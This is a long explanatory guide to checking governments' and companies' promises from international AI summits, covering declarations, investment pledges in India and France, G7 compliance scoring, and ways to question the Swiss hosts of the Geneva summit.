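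The change is more obvious in the reasons they give for testing. In 2024 the founders wanted to advance safety. The AI Security Institute now says that trust in AI and its adoption depend on understanding why AI systems behave as they do. A network with this aim might test how well a model works in Korean or Swahili without ever testing whether it could help someone make a weapon. Both tests are worthwhile, but most people would call only the second one AI safety. A checker could see whether the network's testing has shifted by comparing the subjects of its joint tests before and after December 2025.

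A single score for all this would be misleading, because the governments created the network and have kept it going but have changed its stated purpose.

### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

Observers can learn as much from a government's refusal to make a promise as from a broken promise. For example, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse the Paris statement in February 2025.

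The US declined to give its reasons for not signing the Paris declaration, the Law Gazette reported. The nearest thing to an official explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). But the declaration did not regulate anything, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

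The more specific accounts come from unnamed people. CSIS reported objections to inclusivity and the environment. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, apparently a repost of a newspaper article, cites an official from a country that signed, who was present for the negotiations and said the language on multilateralism had also put the Americans off. The official was well placed to know, but was anonymous and on the other side, so a careful writer would keep the word "reportedly".

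Drafts can help test such accounts. Three versions of the Paris statement are public, including the final one, which the Prime Minister of Canada published.

| Subject | Draft of 30 January | Version of 7 February | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity, sustainability and international cooperation | Included | Included | Included |
| Other forums on AI governance | Takes note of their discussions | Participants "have worked towards a mapping" | Takes note of their discussions |
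| Limit to civil uses of AI | No note in the leaked copy | Footnote | Note |

If American negotiators asked the French to cut the passages they reportedly disliked, they largely failed, because the main themes in the 30 January draft were still in the final text. Earlier drafts might show cuts made before then, but they would not show who asked for them unless they included margin comments.

The January draft already had the weaker wording on other forums, so someone may have briefly added the mapping and then withdrawn it. The missing note on civil uses could also be an accident, since footnotes easily get lost when someone copies a document onto a web page.

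A leaked draft also lets outsiders object before governments sign. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, told Transformer that signing a text like this would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that if it refused, Britain should "strongly consider" refusing too. Both governments refused about a week later.

The British government gave reasons for not signing the summit statement. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that on 11 February 2025 the Prime Minister's office said the statement did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security" and denied that Britain was following the United States. A government spokesperson said the statement offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address the "harder questions" of national security.

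Lord Effingham, a member of the House of Lords, asked about the refusal again that July. Baroness Twycross replied by letter 17 days later, repeating the spokesperson's explanation almost word for word (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Twycross was the minister for gambling and heritage, so the person who answers for a decision may not have been closely involved in making it.

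This explanation has not convinced everyone. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. In an article carried by Unique Tokens, a person close to the government suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", which seems inconsistent with the explanation that it was too vague.

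All the G7 countries, including Britain, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year after the Paris summit, according to Brookings. That declaration had no concrete commitments either. If a lack of practical clarity was a good enough reason for Britain to refuse in Paris, it should have been one in New Delhi. Perhaps the government had changed its mind or did not want to offend India, and it would be fair to ask ministers which.

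### The American signature in New Delhi

The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had "totally" rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported the speech on 20 February, before the declaration came out. Common Dreams, an American news site, concluded from it that the United States would apparently not sign. That was a reasonable guess, especially after Paris, but it proved wrong within a day. Someone who saw only the list of signatories could have wrongly reported that the United States had come to support international cooperation on AI rules.

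The full speech helps reconcile the two records. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) objected mainly to "bureaucracies and centralized control", and he accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He also called for an American policy framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property, so he did not object to rules as such. A voluntary declaration creates no bureaucracy, so a government with these views could sign it.

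It still fits awkwardly with Kratsios's warning, in the same speech, that other countries should not join "purely symbolic" international efforts, since critics described the declaration in much the same way.

Later conduct suggests the speech was the better guide to American policy. In November 2026, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A policy of opposing international bodies with power over AI, but not every voluntary text, would fit both the US refusal to sign in Paris and its signature in New Delhi.

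### An agreement that nobody wrote down

Trump also met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. The meeting was not part of the AI summit series, whose recent declarations leave out military uses. But officials also announce agreements orally at those summits, and Bessent's claim can be checked in the same way.

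The first check is whether the official described the promise consistently. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, includes two versions of the agreement that Bessent gave in the same interview. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then chose each target by itself, that would break the first version but not the second.

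Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave the other side's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control at all times. The report did not mention military decisions. Xinhua wrote that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presented the AI measures only as something Xi thought they should do.

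The American government had not published an account of the talks by 20 November, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported the following week that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

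The Chinese and US governments can put things in writing when they want to. After Xi's visit to Washington that September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gave a numbered list of the results, one of which was that the leaders recalled having been allies in the Second World War. A limit on the use of AI in war also seems important enough to put in writing.

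The evidence shows only that Bessent said there was an agreement. He may still be right, because two leaders can agree in conversation before their officials draft anything, and governments often keep military matters secret. Reuters kept "Bessent says" in its headline, while VOA and TechRadar left it out and reported the agreement as a fact. A checker should record the agreement as unconfirmed, with the date, and look again if either government publishes a text.

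### How the G7 Research Group scores leaders

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published yearly scores since 1996 for how well G7 governments keep their leaders' promises. Its method would suit the AI summits because it scores each government separately, even on a promise they all made together.

The group uses three scores:

- **+1** for full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
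- **−1** for failure to comply, or for action that goes against the promise

The group's analysts rely on public documents and media reports. The latest results are in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which covers the year after the June 2025 summit in Canada. The average compliance score was +0.61, which the group also gives as 80%.

The percentages look generous because the conversion turns scores of −1, 0 and +1 into 0%, 50% and 100%. A government that kept every promise only partly would get 50%, so 80% does not mean that the leaders kept four promises out of five.

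One of the scored promises was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, including support for access to computing power. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU each scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average was +0.75, or 88%, up from +0.50 in the interim report, which covered the period to late December 2025.

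The example also shows how easy a promise can be to keep. The leaders named no sum, so a government can "sustain" its investment by carrying on as before. In December 2025, G7 ministers published a blueprint for AI adoption by small firms, which the G7 (2025) presented as a response to the leaders' promises. The blueprint may be useful to these firms, but it is not an investment and does not give them access to a computer. Scorers need to decide in advance whether such documents count.

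Even a perfect score would not show that more small firms had adopted AI, or that governments had acted because of the summit.

Averages also hide how much scores vary between promises. A government that fully keeps half its promises and acts against the other half gets the same 50% as one that makes some progress on all of them. The United States averaged +0.45 despite scoring −1 on three of its 20 promises.

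Most promises are never scored. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored 20 of the summit's 148. In *G7 France*, Scott, the group's legal director, counts 70 promises on digital technology at the same summit, of which just over 67%, or about 47, were on AI. Only two of the 20 scored promises mention AI by name, the one on small firms and one on energy systems. Those two results are too few to grade the G7's work on AI as a whole.

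The report is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary gives the promise on border management a score of +0.88, but its detailed table gives all eight members +1. The overall average matches the table. Mistakes like this are hard to avoid in a 671-page report by volunteers, and the group invites corrections, but the table is the safer source for quoting scores.

A scorer could adapt the method to the promise on thresholds. Each of the 27 countries and the EU would get +1 if it put forward a proposal before the Paris summit, 0 if it could show that it had worked on one, and −1 if it had done nothing. No government could excuse itself by pointing to the other 27 signatories. A government that worked in secret would score badly, so the scorer should ask each ministry for evidence before assigning scores.

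### Harms that no promise covers

Governments can improve their compliance scores by promising less, because the scores only cover promises they made. Shamir and Khullar (2025) observed in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of the leading AI models was mostly absent from the 2025 G7 summit. The leaders lost no points for this omission.

Amnesty International made a similar criticism of the New Delhi summit, but about governments' own use of AI. In its *Global/India* (2026), senior director Erika Guevara Rosas contrasted the summit's rhetoric with "harmful deployment" of AI in India. She said facial recognition and automated public services there threatened privacy and access to social protection, and had led to discrimination against marginalised communities. She wanted governments to adopt binding rules prohibiting technologies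 incompatible with human rights.

Amnesty cited two of its own investigations as evidence. In 2024 it documented how an automated system in the state of Telangana excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing. In 2021 it investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, the state's capital. These findings are serious, but they predate the summit and come from one state, so they do not by themselves show what the national government, which hosted the summit, was doing in 2026. Amnesty also said that mass surveillance was expanding in India, but gave no separate example in this press release.

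The day before the summit's declaration came out, India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "huge consensus" on the text and hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse it, Common Dreams reported. More than 80 countries did endorse it. The government also pointed to the companies' new commitments, its forecast of investment and its aim of "democratising" AI. These claims may all be true, but they don't address Amnesty's criticism, because none of them concerns what the police or a welfare office are allowed to do with AI.

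Amnesty was right on its main point. It published its criticism on 20 February 2026, a day before the declaration, and the final text contained no binding limits on governments' use of AI. Amnesty was less accurate in calling civil society's involvement "woefully absent from the start", because civil society groups had sessions in the main programme, though they had no defined way to contribute to the final text.

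For harms like these, checkers should compare a government's conduct with its constitution, its own laws and the human rights treaties it has ratified, rather than with a summit declaration. Those laws and treaties bind the government whatever it signs at a summit. In Telangana, for example, checkers would ask how many people lost their benefits because of the automated system, how many of those decisions were wrong, and whether the people affected could appeal.

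## Checking investment and funding announcements

Investment pledges come with a figure, so they look easier to check than promises about safety or inclusion. But a checker has to take a headline total apart before comparing it with anything:

- Who will pay, and how much of the money is borrowed or a partner's?
- Over how many years?
- In which currency did the investor make the pledge?
- Was it public before the summit?
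- Does it depend on permits, electricity or customers?
- Does anyone else count the same money?
- Who will use what it pays for?

Stock exchange filings and earnings calls usually contain answers to more of these questions than ministers' speeches do, because listed companies have to be careful about what they tell investors.

### The New Delhi total

India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave several versions of the total. On 17 February 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau reported his view that more than $200 billion was "likely to flow" into Indian AI over the next two years. The same day, Roy (2026) reported in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* that India hoped for "as much as" $200 billion over the next few years. The two accounts differ on the period and on whether $200 billion was a minimum or a maximum.

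Three days later, Vaishnaw said that infrastructure investments had passed $250 billion and that the number was "growing each day", according to Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026). He counted about $20 billion of venture capital and "deep tech" investment separately. His ministry's closing list, published by Asianet Newsable, again gave the figure as "over USD 200 billion".

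Some later accounts treated these forecasts as money already set aside. For instance, Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* describes $250 billion as "dedicated" to infrastructure and research.

The closing list gives amounts for five investors: Reliance Industries ($110 billion), Adani ($100 billion), Google ($15 billion), and the venture capital firms Lightspeed ($10 billion) and General Catalyst ($5 billion). These add up to $240 billion, so the ministry could easily reach its total by counting every pledge in full, regardless of its deadline.

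The total is spread over several years, so the amount per year is much smaller. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, pledged $110 billion over seven years starting in 2026, according to TelecomTV's *India’s Reliance to pump $110bn into AI infrastructure*. *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), a press release that Adani Enterprises filed with the stock exchanges, gives a deadline of 2035. Google's money covers 2026 to 2030. Roy adds Amazon's $35 billion by 2030 and Microsoft's $17.5 billion over four years to the $200 billion.

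The table spreads each pledge evenly, counting ten years for Adani and five for Amazon.

| Investor | Pledge | Period | Average per year | Two years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion | 7 years | $15.7 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Adani | $100 billion | 10 years | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Google | $15 billion | 5 years | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Amazon | $35 billion | 5 years | $7 billion | $14 billion |
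| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | 4 years | $4.4 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Total | $277.5 billion | | $40.1 billion | $80.2 billion |

These five companies would spend about $80 billion in two years, and spending on the three largest items in the ministry's list would total only $57 billion. Other investors would have to spend $120 billion for the minister's two-year forecast to come true. The $80 billion is itself probably too high, because spending on large construction projects tends to start slowly. The $200 billion makes sense as a total of pledges, but not as a forecast of spending by February 2028.

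### Older pledges and shared money

Google and its Indian partner announced Google's centre in Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh, on 14 October 2025, four months before the summit, in Adani Enterprises' *Adani and Google partner to build India’s largest data centre campus* (2025). Microsoft announced its $17.5 billion in December. Together with Amazon's earlier plan, these investments total $67.5 billion, so the summit did not bring in about a third of the $200 billion. The ministry should at least give the original dates, even if, as a host could reply, companies sometimes time their announcements with a summit in view.

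The Adani and Reliance totals were new, but both included older projects. Adani's pledge builds on data centres the company already had and on its October agreement with Google. Reliance had already started building its first gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) of data centre capacity.

Google and Adani may also be counting some of the same money. Google's $15 billion covers data centre operations, undersea cables and clean energy. AdaniConneX, a joint venture of the Adani Group, is building much of the data centre, and IANS's *AdaniConneX to Build $10B AI-Ready Data Centre Hub in Visakhapatnam* (2026) reports that about $10 billion of Adani's $100 billion is for this project. Some of that $10 billion is in both pledges if Google's figure includes what it will pay AdaniConneX to use the buildings, but not if it covers only Google's own equipment and cables.

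In July 2026, Adani's chief financial officer, Jugeshinder Singh, explained the financing to investors, which made an overlap between Adani's and Google's pledges seem more likely. According to Outlook Business' *₹30,000 crore for 400 MW* (2026), lenders will provide 70–80% of the construction money, and service contracts worth about ten years of revenue will back the loans. Adani's "direct investment" here is therefore mostly debt, which Google's payments should eventually cover. Until one of the companies publishes a breakdown, the safest figure for the combined pledges of Reliance, Adani and Google is $215–225 billion.

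Other partnerships need the same check. Adani's plan also relies on campuses with Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune, and a unit of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel is developing part of the Visakhapatnam hub.

Adani also expects its investment to "catalyse" another $150 billion from manufacturers, cloud companies and others. Together these would form what it calls a $250 billion "ecosystem", which is easy to confuse with the minister's $250 billion. Nobody had pledged the extra $150 billion, so it does not belong in any total.

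### What Reliance promised

Ambani pledged 10 trillion rupees (10 lakh crore), which was worth about $110 billion in February. At the exchange rate implied by Reliance's accounts for the year to March 2026, about 95 rupees to the dollar, the pledge was worth $105 billion, although Reliance had not changed it. A checker should follow the rupee figure and convert it only for comparison.

The promise works out at about 1.43 trillion rupees a year. In the year to March 2026, the whole group, which also runs refineries, shops and a mobile network, had capital expenditure of 1.44 trillion rupees, according to The Tribune's *Reliance Industries records consolidated revenue of Rs 11,75,919 crore*. To keep the promise, Reliance would have to roughly double its capital spending or move most of it away from its other businesses.

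Morgan Stanley considered Reliance's $110 billion AI investment plan possible. The bank estimated that Reliance might have to raise $4–5 billion a year, for example by making money from its telecom fibre, according to Free Press Journal's *Reliance Industries Ltd Pivots To AI With $110 Billion Investment Plan* (2026). It expected most of the spending to come late in the investment period, and noted that Reliance had given "limited detail". It also expected partnerships with Meta and Google to reduce what Reliance itself had to pay.

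Morgan Stanley expected the $110 billion to cover 10 gigawatts of renewable energy and storage as well as data centres and chips. Adani lists $55 billion for renewable energy in addition to its $100 billion. The two headline sums therefore cover different things, and neither is purely spending on AI.

### Contracts, construction and spending by late 2026

The Visakhapatnam hub had a contractor, and construction began in April 2026. By August, AdaniConneX had an order for the first 400 MW of the planned 1,000. Outlook Business put the construction cost of this phase at up to 300 billion rupees, or about $3.2 billion. That is 3% of Adani's pledge, but it is the cost of work ordered, not money already spent. The estimate excludes the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), which the customer will supply. In July, Adani Enterprises raised 150 billion rupees by selling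 shares but did not explicitly reserve any of it for Visakhapatnam.

Officials and executives give different opening dates. N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, chose India's Independence Day, August 15, 2028, for the inauguration (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). Alexander Smith, a Google executive, had expected the first phase to be running by late 2028 and all phases within five years, by 2031 (Business Standard, *Google eyes first phase of Vizag AI hub by 2028*). Parts of the hub could therefore open after the period that Google's $15 billion covers, but Google would still have kept its pledge if it had spent the money by the end of 2030.

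Naidu also said that Andhra Pradesh had attracted investment proposals worth 32.49 trillion rupees since June 2024. At 95 rupees to the dollar, this is over $340 billion, more than the minister's total for AI in all of India. Naidu's figure presumably covers every industry, but it also shows that a "proposal" can involve little commitment.

Reliance was working on two data centre projects at Jamnagar in Gujarat. In June, Ambani told shareholders that the first 120 MW would be ready by the end of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Ambani lays out sovereign AI, satellite playbook*. In February, the report on Morgan Stanley's analysis had dated the same capacity to the second half of the 2026 financial year, which ended in March. Either the project was late or someone had confused the financial year with the calendar year. For the second project, Reliance is to build 168 MW within two years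 and Meta will lease capacity there, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026).

Reliance's spending is harder to determine. According to Free Press Journal's *Reliance Industries Reports Strong Q2* (2026), the group's capital expenditure from July to September 2026 was about 382 billion rupees, mainly for oil-to-chemicals and new energy projects. At that rate, it would spend only 6% more in a year than it did in the year to March, so the large increase that the pledge requires had not begun. Outsiders cannot work out the AI share from the group total, because some of the energy spending may count towards the AI pledge.

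None of these investors had missed a final deadline, because the earliest falls around the end of 2029. Soon after the summit, Ajey Lele questioned in The Wire how much of the investment would materialise, and nine months later it was still too early to know. The minister's two-year forecast can be checked first, in February 2028, before the first phase of the Google hub is supposed to open.

The government set itself a much shorter deadline, saying at the summit that it would add 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks" to the more than 38,000 in its shared computing programme for start-ups, researchers and public institutions. Four months later, Financial Express put the number approved under the programme at roughly 18,700. The newspaper may have used an old figure, but anyone checking the promise would need to establish the starting number before counting new GPUs.

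### Who will use the data centres

Investment in India may not be intended for Indian users. Meta's capacity at Jamnagar will serve its global infrastructure and core business, according to the companies' joint statement. Adani promised to reserve "a significant portion" of GPU capacity for Indian start-ups and researchers, but gave no percentage. The promise probably won't apply to the first phase at Visakhapatnam, because the customer will own the chips there.

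The Indian public will bear some of the cost. The government has announced a long-term tax holiday for data centres, and a fair account of the benefits would subtract the lost tax. Local people may gain jobs and training, but may also worry about water and electricity. Smith said that the Google hub would be air-cooled and use about as much water as an office of its size, and that Google would continue to provide independent reports. These are good claims to check once the centre is running, because water use is measurable and Google should have little reason to withhold the figures if the site is air-cooled.

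### The Paris totals

President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced €200 billion for European AI. This was a target for money from several sources, not an investment fund, as RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes it. Von der Leyen said that companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and that the EU would add €50 billion.

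Most of the money in both totals was therefore private. The biggest part of the French total was a data centre campus financed by the United Arab Emirates, which had put its investment at €30–50 billion. The €20 billion gap between those figures is almost a fifth of the full €109 billion.

Macron spoke of €109 billion over the coming years and gave no single deadline. That is about €22 billion a year over five years, or €11 billion a year over ten. Adding the French and EU totals together risks double counting, because France is in the EU and an investor could count one French data centre towards both.

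Anyone checking what became of this money has to follow individual projects. A data centre needs a site, planning permission and a grid connection before most of its budget can be spent, and these steps usually leave public records. They can record the latest stage each project has reached (announced, permitted, contracted, under construction or running) and add up the sums for each stage. A project that an investor says it has "launched" should stay at its current stage unless there is a contract or a building site.

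### Current AI and the sustainable AI coalition

The Paris summit also produced two promises meant to serve the public rather than investors. Current AI, a partnership to fund AI in the public interest, started with 400 million and aimed for 2.5 billion. Research ICT Africa gives the first figure in dollars, while other accounts give it in euros. The two currencies were only a few per cent apart at the time, so the discrepancy is small, but it would matter to anyone comparing the pledge with audited accounts. In either currency, the opening sum was 16% of the target.

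A year later, at the New Delhi summit, Current AI demonstrated an open-source handheld assistive device developed with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme. Outsiders can examine the open-source design and see whether anyone else builds on it. But the device does not show how much of the 400 million the founders had paid in, because a prototype like this could cost a tiny fraction of that. To check the funding, outsiders would need accounts showing the cash Current AI had received from each founder and the grants it had paid out. They would also need each founder's pledged amount and payment dates, since founders owe only what they pledged.

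The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI is harder to judge because its headline figure was a number of members instead of a sum of money. According to Research ICT Africa, it had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 governments. The United Kingdom was one of those governments, although it had refused to endorse the main Paris statement. France and India, which hosted summits that celebrated new data centres, were also members.

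Research ICT Africa describes the partners as committed to addressing AI's "planetary impacts". This phrase doesn't specify any action, so a company could join without reducing its electricity use. The coalition's terms of membership would show whether partners must do anything more definite, such as publish the electricity and water use of each data centre. If they must, readers can check the 37 companies' reports. Without such requirements, the number of members is very weak evidence of any environmental benefit.

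The coalition can also be mistakenly credited with other people's work. For example, the observatory on AI's energy use belongs to the International Energy Agency, which is only one of the coalition's partners. The New Delhi summit produced voluntary principles on energy-efficient AI and a playbook on resilient infrastructure. The coalition may have contributed to these, but the shared subject doesn't prove that it did.

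### Investment as a summit outcome

Hosts argue that investment is a proper result of an AI summit. Roy notes the concern that computing power is concentrated in a few rich countries and companies, and Nolan reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country without data centres relies on countries that have them, so building some arguably shares the benefits of AI more widely. Vaishnaw told Roy that AI "must not become exclusive", and that a trusted AI ecosystem would attract investment and speed up adoption. In Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026), he played down the numbers and said the world's confidence in India was what mattered.

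The numbers do not support that last claim very well. Two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, account for $210 billion of the $240 billion in the ministry's closing list. Google and Meta have agreed to use Indian data centres, which does show foreign confidence, but Google had decided on its hub before the summit. A data centre that an American company fills with its own chips also does little to reduce India's dependence on American companies.

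Critics think the deals have displaced the summits' original purpose. Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit continued a shift from governance to commerce that had started in Paris, and she wrote that it often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. A trade fair with more than 850 exhibitors was held beside the summit. Research ICT Africa complained that investment overshadowed any binding agreement and that the declaration did not explain how to pay for the access to AI that it promised.

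The evidence for this is stronger in Paris. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who wrote the RUSI commentary, reported that participating organisations had to arrange sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. However, investment may not have been the cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh also described a wider political shift towards faster AI development and away from regulation, and the American government would probably have resisted stronger safety language even without any investment announcements.

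In New Delhi, companies made two voluntary commitments alongside the deals, but neither dealt with severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control of AI more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. A host could have announced all the investments and still put those subjects on the agenda.

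## Asking questions that can be answered, before and after a summit

It is most useful to ask a company for a date or a document related to a particular promise, so that others can check the reply. The question should also be narrow enough that a refusal to answer is informative. Asking a company whether it takes its promises seriously isn't useful, because it will say yes either way.

SonntagsBlick (2023), a Swiss Sunday newspaper, used the freedom of information law to ask what Albert Rösti, the minister for the environment, transport, energy and communications, had discussed with Roger Schawinski, a media entrepreneur who wanted radio stations to keep broadcasting on FM. The ministry refused because nobody had taken minutes. The refusal was itself informative, because the government extended FM broadcasting that summer, as Schawinski had wanted.

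The same ministry now leads preparations for the Geneva summit, so anyone who asks it about a meeting should request the invitation, participant list, briefing papers and any later emails, as well as the minutes.

### Three weak questions, rewritten

| Weak question | Better question | What a refusal would show |
|---|---|---|
| To a company: "Are you honouring your Seoul commitments?" | "In paragraph VIII you promised to explain how outsiders such as governments help to assess your models. On what date did each government institute first receive your latest model?" | Outsiders cannot confirm that any government tested the model before its release |
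| To a government: "What are you doing about severe AI risks?" | "In Seoul, ministers planned to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit. On what date did you send yours to the other signatories, and will you publish it?" | Often, whether a proposal exists, because officials who withhold a document usually have to confirm that they hold it |
| To a host: "Will civil society have a real say?" | "On what date can people outside government comment on the draft declaration?" | The host has not committed itself to any such opening |

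The better questions leave open whether the promise was kept. A company that gave an institute its model two months before release can say so in one line, and the checker should then report that as prominently as they would have reported a broken promise.

Questions are best sent one at a time, or at least numbered, because a press office that receives five in one paragraph may answer only the easiest. Sending the same question to every signatory makes silence easier to interpret. If nine companies give a date and the tenth does not, it has more to explain than if none had replied. A campaign that asks only one company, as in the Google case, cannot make this comparison.

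### Choosing a route

| Route | Best for | Usual time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press office | A date or a yes or no from a company | A few hours to a week or two | Nobody has to reply |
| Parliamentary question | A figure or an official position | A few days to several weeks | It needs a willing legislator, and the minister can be vague |
| Freedom of information request | Documents that a public body already holds | 20 working days in Britain, 30 days in India and 20 days in Switzerland, if all goes well | Exemptions, and private companies are rarely covered |
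| Shareholder meeting | Who on the board is responsible for a promise | The same day, but only once a year | It works only for companies with outside shareholders, and the questioner needs a share or a shareholder's help |
| Consultation | Changing an agenda or a text before it is final | Often no individual reply | The host can ignore the contribution |

Contentious requests take longer than the legal time limits suggest. The British technology department took about two months to release part of its notes on meetings with technology companies. In Switzerland, a requester can challenge a refusal by asking the federal information commissioner to mediate. In a dispute over papers on American tariffs, the commissioner's office confirmed receipt of a mediation request on 5 February 2026 and issued its recommendation nine weeks later, on 10 April (EDÖB, 2026).

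A request for Swiss documents needed before 21 June 2027 should arrive by 9 March. This allows about 104 days: 20 for the first reply, up to 20 more to ask for mediation, and nine weeks for the mediation. It leaves no time for an extension or a court case, so January would be safer.

Under Swiss law, the public also has no access to the government's positions in current or future negotiations, and can see the papers behind a decision only after the government has made it. A request for the draft declaration before the summit would therefore probably fail. Requests for budgets, sponsor lists and the membership of working groups are more likely to succeed.

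Parliamentary questions can be much faster. On 15 June 2026, the day the G7 summit opened at Évian, just across Lake Geneva, the agenda for question time in the Swiss Parliament (2026) included short, numbered questions on what the summit would cost Switzerland. One was how the government was documenting the amounts so that it could claim a contribution. This is a good model because it can be answered by checking whether anybody was keeping a record. Question time on a similar date in 2027 would fall a week before the Geneva summit.

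Shareholder meetings are also well timed for the Geneva summit. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta usually hold theirs in May or June, and Microsoft holds its meeting in December. Shareholders can ask a question at the meeting with little preparation, but they usually have to submit a formal resolution months earlier.

### What Switzerland has said about its aims

When the Swiss government first announced its plan in June 2025, BAKOM, the federal communications office, wrote that a summit would make it possible to highlight "international law and fundamental rights" in AI. The two priorities on the official summit page of August 2026 are prosperity and progress through AI, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Neither mentions law or rights, though these may still appear in the programme. It would be reasonable to ask which session will deal with them.

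Rösti also wants the summit to help establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV (2026). At a workshop in May, his officials told the Global Network Initiative that they hoped to provide continuity for the outcomes of the series and were considering how to institutionalise it without duplicating other forums. These stated aims make the host unusually easy to question about follow-up, because anyone can ask in 2028 what process Geneva established and who runs it.

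In July, at the UN's Global Dialogue, Rösti called for AI governance to be "genuinely multi-stakeholder", as reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Outsiders have several ways to test this:

- The Road to Geneva consultations will be open to businesses, researchers and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, and organisers can announce their own preparatory events on the summit website.
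- The Plateforme Tripartite, a forum run by the same office, is open to anyone interested. It invited suggestions for the summit's themes in October and November 2025. Together with a survey of federal offices, this produced over 80 responses.
- In April 2026 the platform received a report on a separate consultation, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). The organisers held an invitation-only roundtable, moderated partly by two Swiss ambassadors, and collected 55 written submissions.

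Contributors to the April consultation were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. They wanted a few practical results, such as audit templates, and a credible way to follow up on them. They also asked for transparency about who sets the agenda, how participants are selected and what happens to contributions. The report lists participants and respondents but, under the consultation's rules, does not attribute views to named people. Outsiders can therefore compare the requests with the summit's results, but they cannot easily tell whose requests succeeded.

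### The budget and the sponsors

*Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of papers from UVEK (Rösti's ministry) and EDA (the foreign ministry), contains more detailed plans. The papers, published on a Swiss freedom of information website, date mostly from 2025 and include drafts, so the plans may have changed.

The draft budget of December 2025 totals 4.9 million Swiss francs, or 5.4 million with a reserve. It allows 14,000 francs for involving Swiss stakeholders, less than 0.3% of the total, and 85,000 for about five international working groups. A dinner or reception for some 150 ministers and important guests is budgeted at 25,000. The Plateforme Tripartite already exists and an online consultation is cheap, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop asked most consistently for travel money, and the draft has no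 line for it. The closest line is 30,000 francs for the expenses of speakers, panellists and other important external participants.

The sponsorship offer deserves more attention because every sponsor gets some entries to the core summit, which is invitation-only and sells no tickets.

| Sponsor level | Minimum contribution | Entries to the core summit | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 250,000 francs | 6 | A panel seat in the official programme and two places at a dinner for top executives |
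| Silver | 75,000 francs | 4 | Its own event in the side programme |
| Bronze | 25,000 francs | 2 | An exhibition stand |
| Light | 5,000 francs | 1 | Its logo on the website |

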